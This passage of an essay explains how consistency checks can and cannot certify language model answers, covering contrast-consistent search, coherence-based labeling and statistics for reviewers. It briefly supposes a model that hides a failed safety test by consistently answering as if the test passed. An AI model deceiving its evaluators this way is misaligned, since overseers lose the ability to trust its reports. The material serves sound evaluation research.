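The explanation comes from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can reconstruct it after some symbols have changed. Trevisan (2004) explains in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* that to correct e errors, any two valid strings must differ in at least 2e + 1 places. The answers of a linear function form a valid string. Two different linear functions differ in half of their places, so a list of answers with few errors is close to only one of them.

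Rankings can be much closer together. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of 50 cities changes only one of the 1,225 comparisons, so requiring the answers to fit a ranking cannot guarantee that even one error can be corrected. That is why changing one answer in a cyclic triple can produce any of three different rankings. Possible worlds can also differ in a single fact, such as who won a particular match.

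A linear function links every answer to all the others, so a random test is equally likely to involve any input. But the answers to many open-ended questions have few links to other answers. A false belief about an obscure event may have no consequences that a tester would think to ask about. There is no known way to split "Is this drug safe for children?" into two random questions whose answers add up to the answer to the original question.

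Trevisan mentions similar tests and correction methods for polynomials of low degree. These could certify a model's answers in some areas of mathematics, but not its answers about history, medicine or its own behavior.

### Consistency as a specification

A developer might still require consistency as part of a specification, because sound consistency rules need no answer key and give no false alarms. Fluri and colleagues choose such rules even though looser ones would find more faults.

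Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could also expose lies, assuming that consistent answers are easier to give when telling the truth. In cross-examination, for example, an honest witness can answer each new question from memory, while a liar has to work out what the false story implies. A model asked each question in a fresh session also can't look back at its earlier answers.

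Fluri and colleagues don't test this assumption, and it could fail for a capable model. Such a model doesn't need to remember its earlier answers if it can work out the same story each time. For example, a model that hides a failed safety test could answer every question as if the test had passed. This is easy if few other facts depend on the test, or if the model can say that it doesn't know.

Honest models can also be consistently wrong, because they learn from human writing, which contains popular misconceptions and the conclusions people draw from them. A second model trained on similar text may agree with the first, so agreement between models is not strong evidence of truth either.

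Passing is evidence of correctness only if incorrect models fail more often than correct ones. Suppose half of all candidate models are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable ones and 30% of the others pass a test. A model that passes then has a 75% chance of being reliable. If developers train on the test until 90% of the unreliable models pass too, that chance falls to 50%, the same as before the test, although a violation still proves a mistake. Improvements on one rule often fail to carry over to others, so a test with rules the developers have not trained on would be more informative.

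### Searching inside a model for the truth

Some researchers have tried to use consistency to find out what a model internally represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. It gives a model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads the text. A simple formula called a probe turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that "Yes" is correct and p⁻ that "No" is correct. The method adjusts the probe to make

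(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

as small as possible, averaged over all the questions. The first term enforces the negation rule. Without the second, the probe could answer 50% to everything.

On ten sets of questions, the probe trained only for consistency was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models, compared with 67.2% for the best way of reading the models' own answers. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, putting absurd false answers before the question lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of the consistency probe. These models were small by current standards.

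The method cannot identify which of its two groups of answers is true, because flipping every answer satisfies the negation rule equally well. Burns and colleagues used the answer key to pick the better of the two labelings. They also explain how conjunctions could identify the true group: if two claims are in opposite groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group containing it is the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of rule in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to remove the need for an answer key.

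Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the negation rule leaves far more than two possibilities. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Let p⁺ be 1 and p⁻ be 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms in the formula are then zero, which is the best possible score. The proof shows that such a solution exists, but not that a simple probe can express it or that the search will find it.

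Their experiments showed that the search does find such solutions. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many perfectly identified the added word instead. When the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

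In another experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except on questions about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies, while probes did well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes in the earlier experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not what Alice believed.

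Contrast-consistent search gave answers similar to those of a standard statistical method that ignores the negation rule, so its success may have little to do with consistency.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the properties that behave like truth are few enough for researchers to list them all and pick the right one. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. A person's beliefs can obey rules about conjunctions and implications as well as the negation rule, so adding such rules might not separate that person's beliefs from the model's own.

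### Labels that predict each other

Wen and colleagues use consistency in a different way. Their method, internal coherence maximization, starts with a few random true-or-false labels. It then adds or changes labels one at a time to find a set that scores well on

α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions).

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. Under the contradiction rules, two different answers to a math problem cannot both be correct, and A and B cannot each be better than the other. Finally, the method trains the model on the labels it has found.

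| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |

These results are close to those of training with an answer key, but Wen and colleagues conclude that the most important part of the method is how well the labels predict each other, not whether they are consistent. Removing the contradiction rules made results on misconceptions only moderately worse. The rules were essential for comparing chatbot answers, though, because without them the method almost always gave every item the same label.

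The method therefore works when the pretrained model already has a clear concept of what the tester wants. Wen and colleagues tested the opposite case with pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have learned this preference in pretraining, and the method did no better than guessing. They say people should still check that the model interprets its instructions as intended. The linearity test needs a similar check, because it cannot distinguish the intended function from another linear one.

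*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. It defines coherence as the probability the pretrained model assigns to all of its answers taken together, which is not the same as the answers being free of contradiction. Preferring coherent answers keeps the model close to what it learned from its training text. The paper argues that this is the best starting point available in practice, because no other approximation rests on as much data. But a misconception widespread in the training text could be highly coherent in this sense. The paper also calls the full training process semi-supervised, because only the coherence step uses no labels.

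In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 to test contrast-consistent search and several related methods on harder data. One of these methods is an alternative to internal coherence maximization that requires less computation. The two methods had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work.

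When the prompt for a math problem said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by correctness.

The methods also had trouble when almost all the training examples were of one kind. In one test, the task was to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labeled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but 0.67 with the smaller one.

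The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political value judgments as to solutions to math problems. Combining the methods with labeled easy questions helped in some cases, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that without an answer key, such failures may go unnoticed until they cause serious harm. They did not study more demanding consistency rules or models that deliberately interfere with the search.

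### What a reviewer can do with the results

A reviewer can use a high violation rate to reject a system. Suppose an application can tolerate errors in at most 2% of comparisons. With k = 3, a violation rate above 6% proves that the system exceeds this limit. If 90 of 1,000 independent triples are cyclic, the violation rate is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7.2% to 10.8%. Even at the lower end of the interval, at least 2.4% of the comparisons are wrong. If only 30 triples are cyclic, the lower bound on the error rate is about 1%. This result doesn't justify rejecting the system, but it doesn't show that the system meets the limit.

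Consistency can also be one of several conditions for approval, especially if the application depends on it, for example when a system picks the best of many options by comparing them in pairs. The reviewer should then keep some of the rules secret from the developers. For methods that read a model's activations, Farquhar and colleagues recommend adding an irrelevant feature to the prompts, such as a random word, to see whether the method detects that feature instead of the truth.

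To approve a system as accurate, the reviewer also needs to verify a random sample of its answers, because consistency checks cannot put an upper limit on the error rate. If 300 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate for questions of that kind is below about 1%.

When a model's answers are consistent, verifying a few of them can show that the rest are correct. Suppose a model predicts whether a price will pass each of ten levels from $100 to $190, and answers yes up to $120 and no from $130. A reviewer needs to verify only those two answers, because if the price passes $120 but not $130, all ten are correct. Similarly, if a model's 1,225 pairwise comparisons of 50 cities contain no cycle, the reviewer can verify just the 49 comparisons between neighbors in the model's ranking. If those are correct, so are the others.

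This works because the rules connect the verified answers to the rest. If people can verify only the easy questions, a model could answer all of those correctly and still give consistent but false answers to the hard ones. A verified answer helps with a hard question only if it implies or excludes some answer to that question. Without such a connection, a reviewer can use consistency checks to reject a system but not to approve it.
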